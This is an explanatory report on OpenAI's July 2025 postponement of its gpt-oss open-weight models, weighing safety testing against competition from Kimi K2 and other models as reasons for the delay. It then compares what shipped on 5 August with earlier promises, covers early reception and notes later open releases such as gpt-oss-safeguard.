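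The sixth was about the threshold for "High". OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, so outsiders can only compare the scores with one another. METR also pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert scores in three of four earlier biology tests, all except the one on published protocols. Scoring below o3 therefore offers limited reassurance, and the verdict on biology depends heavily on the models' weakness at fixing laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have drawn out everything the model could do.

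METR's approval was also limited, because METR reviewed OpenAI's methods and results but did not judge whether the company should release the weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account, and it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request. METR said the approval process did not change its conclusions.

A "High" result would have been a much bigger problem for gpt-oss than for a product that OpenAI runs itself. On 17 July, in the week originally planned for the open model's release, OpenAI published its safety report on ChatGPT agent. It treated the agent as "High" in biology, but it can still monitor how people use the agent and add safeguards.

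### Which tests came after 11 July?

OpenAI has not published dates for the individual tests, but other models' release dates indicate when it ran some of them. OpenAI wrote that two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, came out partway through its work and that it added them to its biology comparisons. Willison (2025) lists Kimi K2 as released on 11 July and Qwen3 Thinking on 25 July. OpenAI must therefore have tested Qwen3 Thinking during the delay, and very probably Kimi K2 as well.

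These are very unlikely to be the tests Altman had in mind, because Kimi K2 had been released only hours before his post and Qwen3 Thinking came out two weeks after it.

Some of the work was finished before the delay. SecureBio also ran biology tests, in which the adapted gpt-oss-120b did about as well as o3 and a few points better than DeepSeek's R1. Wallace and colleagues left the two new Chinese models out of this comparison because SecureBio had finished its analysis before those models came out. The cybersecurity work probably began much earlier, since the paper's reference list gives 16 May as the access date for the website of a hacking competition that supplied some of the puzzles.

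The reviewers' recommendations are harder to date. According to METR, OpenAI asked only for changes that it could make within 14 business days. There were 16 business days between Altman's post and the release, so OpenAI could have done this work during the delay. But it could equally have set that limit in June, with the July launch in mind. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published that November, describes the review as a "multi-week process" that changed the company's final methods, but also gives no dates.

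OpenAI ran some safety comparisons after 11 July, but no published document identifies the "additional safety tests" or shows why they were necessary.

### Was Kimi K2 the real reason?

Another possible explanation for the delay is that OpenAI had seen Moonshot's Kimi K2 and decided that its own model would look weak. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on the same day as Altman's post, a few hours earlier. Nathan Lambert, who writes the language-model newsletter Interconnects, considered it the best open model available "by a clear margin".

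In martinald's Hacker News thread, *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model* (2025), one commenter guessed within an hour that OpenAI's results were worse than Kimi K2's. Others suspected that OpenAI was reacting to Grok 4, a new model from Musk's xAI. None of them offered evidence beyond the timing. At the end of July, after several more strong Chinese releases, Willison wondered whether OpenAI was waiting until its model was "notably better" than those models. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, presented the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese open models. His newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which makes some of those models.

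OpenAI was testing how capable the model would be after someone had removed its safety training, and a bad result would have been a reason not to release it at all. The commenter who blamed Kimi K2 misunderstood this, arguing that safety could not be the true reason for the postponement because users can remove a model's safety training anyway.

Some indirect evidence supports the competitive explanation. Altman's 2022 email shows that he had wanted to release an open model before Stability AI did, and Warren had listed rivals' announcements among the usual causes of OpenAI's delays. Kimi K2 also made it harder for Altman to deliver the model he had described in April, one better than any open-source model then available.

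But someone at OpenAI told Lambert that the rumour was "very likely not true". This is weak evidence, since the person was anonymous, had an interest in denying the rumour and was not certain. A better reason for doubt is that the two models were not close substitutes. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, nearly nine times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and needs far more expensive hardware, so a developer who wanted a model for a laptop could not have used it instead.

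Yuchen Jin gave a third account in a post that Gizmodo reproduced. He had heard that OpenAI "realized a big issue just before release", for a reason he called absurd and said he could not reveal. This would explain the sudden change of plan better than the other two accounts, but it is hearsay. Wallace and colleagues tested a "near-final" version of gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI made at least some late changes to the model. Developers often do this, and nothing connects these changes with Jin's story.

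Safety testing was probably at least part of the reason for the July postponement. OpenAI had promised the testing in March and later published substantial results from it. Competition may also have contributed, but the evidence for that is almost entirely the timing.

The arrival of two new Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, made it easier for OpenAI to justify the release. In SecureBio's tests, the adapted gpt-oss-120b had beaten DeepSeek's R1, then the strongest open model available for comparison. OpenAI could now show that other open models already scored about as well on most of its biology tests, and it concluded that gpt-oss would add little to the danger. OpenAI did not adapt the Chinese models for misuse, so it probably underestimated them. Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of releases could each add only a little danger and still reach a dangerous level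 together.

### What shipped on 5 August

OpenAI released the weights 25 days after Altman's post. That was 127 days after the announcement of 31 March, 36 days after the end of June and 18 to 22 days after the planned week in July. The release was still within the promised period of "this summer".

OpenAI had described or considered most of the features in public. Others come from the TechCrunch report in April.

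| Feature | Where it came from | What OpenAI shipped |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the level of o3-mini | February poll | Yes, gpt-oss-20b, by OpenAI's own tests |
| A phone-sized model | February poll | No |
| Runs on people's own machines | Heidel, March | Yes, though gpt-oss-120b needs an 80-gigabyte GPU |
| Reasoning | Altman, March | Yes |
| No limit on large companies | Altman, March | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |
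| Reasoning that users can switch off | TechCrunch, April | Partly: low, medium and high settings |
| Handing hard questions to OpenAI's larger models | TechCrunch, April | No such built-in feature announced |
| Better than any other open model | Altman, April | Not established |

The gpt-oss-120b model has 117 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion, but they use only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion of them for each word or part of a word, which makes them faster. OpenAI also compressed most of the weights to a little over four bits each. At two bytes per weight, gpt-oss-120b would take up about 234 gigabytes, but the compressed version fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs in 16 gigabytes of memory.

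In the February poll, Altman had asked people to choose between an o3-mini-level model and a phone-sized one, so OpenAI had not promised both. OpenAI reported that the smaller model it released performed about as well as o3-mini and that the larger one came close to o4-mini, a newer and stronger model, so the release exceeded the first option. It did not include a phone-sized model, since even the smaller one needed 16 gigabytes of memory, more than most phones had in 2025.

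According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b got 50.4% of a set of 2025 competition mathematics problems right on the low reasoning setting and 92.5% on the high one. The low setting gives quicker answers to easy questions, which was the purpose of the reported on-off switch.

OpenAI did not describe a "handoff" in either the announcement or the model card. The gpt-oss models can call outside tools, so a developer could build something similar by letting them send difficult questions to a larger model. OpenAI did not offer gpt-oss through its own API at launch, but said it might consider doing so.

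"Best-in-class" is the hardest claim to judge. OpenAI used the phrase in its announcement and wrote that the models beat open models of similar size at reasoning. But the detailed scores in the announcement compared gpt-oss only with OpenAI's own models, so readers could not use them to check the claim against models from DeepSeek or Alibaba. The claim was also narrower than Altman's in April, which was not limited to models of similar size.

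Early outside opinion was mixed. Willison found the models "very impressive". In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a round-up of first reactions, thezvi concluded that they were clearly good at the kinds of reasoning OpenAI had trained them for but knew little about the world. He noted that many users reported trouble with tools and other tasks, and that many complained about intrusive safety measures, but cautioned that some people may have set the models up wrongly.

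OpenAI's own figures support the complaint about knowledge. On a test of short factual questions, without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% incorrectly. OpenAI expected this, because smaller models can store fewer facts. The models may well have been the best of their size at reasoning in August 2025, but first impressions can't establish that, and they don't support the broader claim that gpt-oss was better than every other open model.

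### Open releases since August 2025

OpenAI did not commit to a successor when it released gpt-oss. It did promise to publish a report and an evaluation dataset at the end of a $500,000 competition to find safety flaws in the models, but it gave no calendar date in the announcement.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models based on the two it released in August. They check whether text breaks rules written by the user, so a forum could use them to screen posts. They are specialised tools rather than a new generation of general-purpose models.

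In mid-2026 OpenAI still kept its most capable systems closed, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had argued on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called a dystopia. His view was not a statement of company policy, but it contrasts with Altman's remark about the "wrong side of history". Moonshot planned to release the full weights of Kimi K3, its newest model, by 27 July 2026.

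OpenAI may have released other open-weight models by December 2026. There is no clear evidence of a new dated commitment to score.
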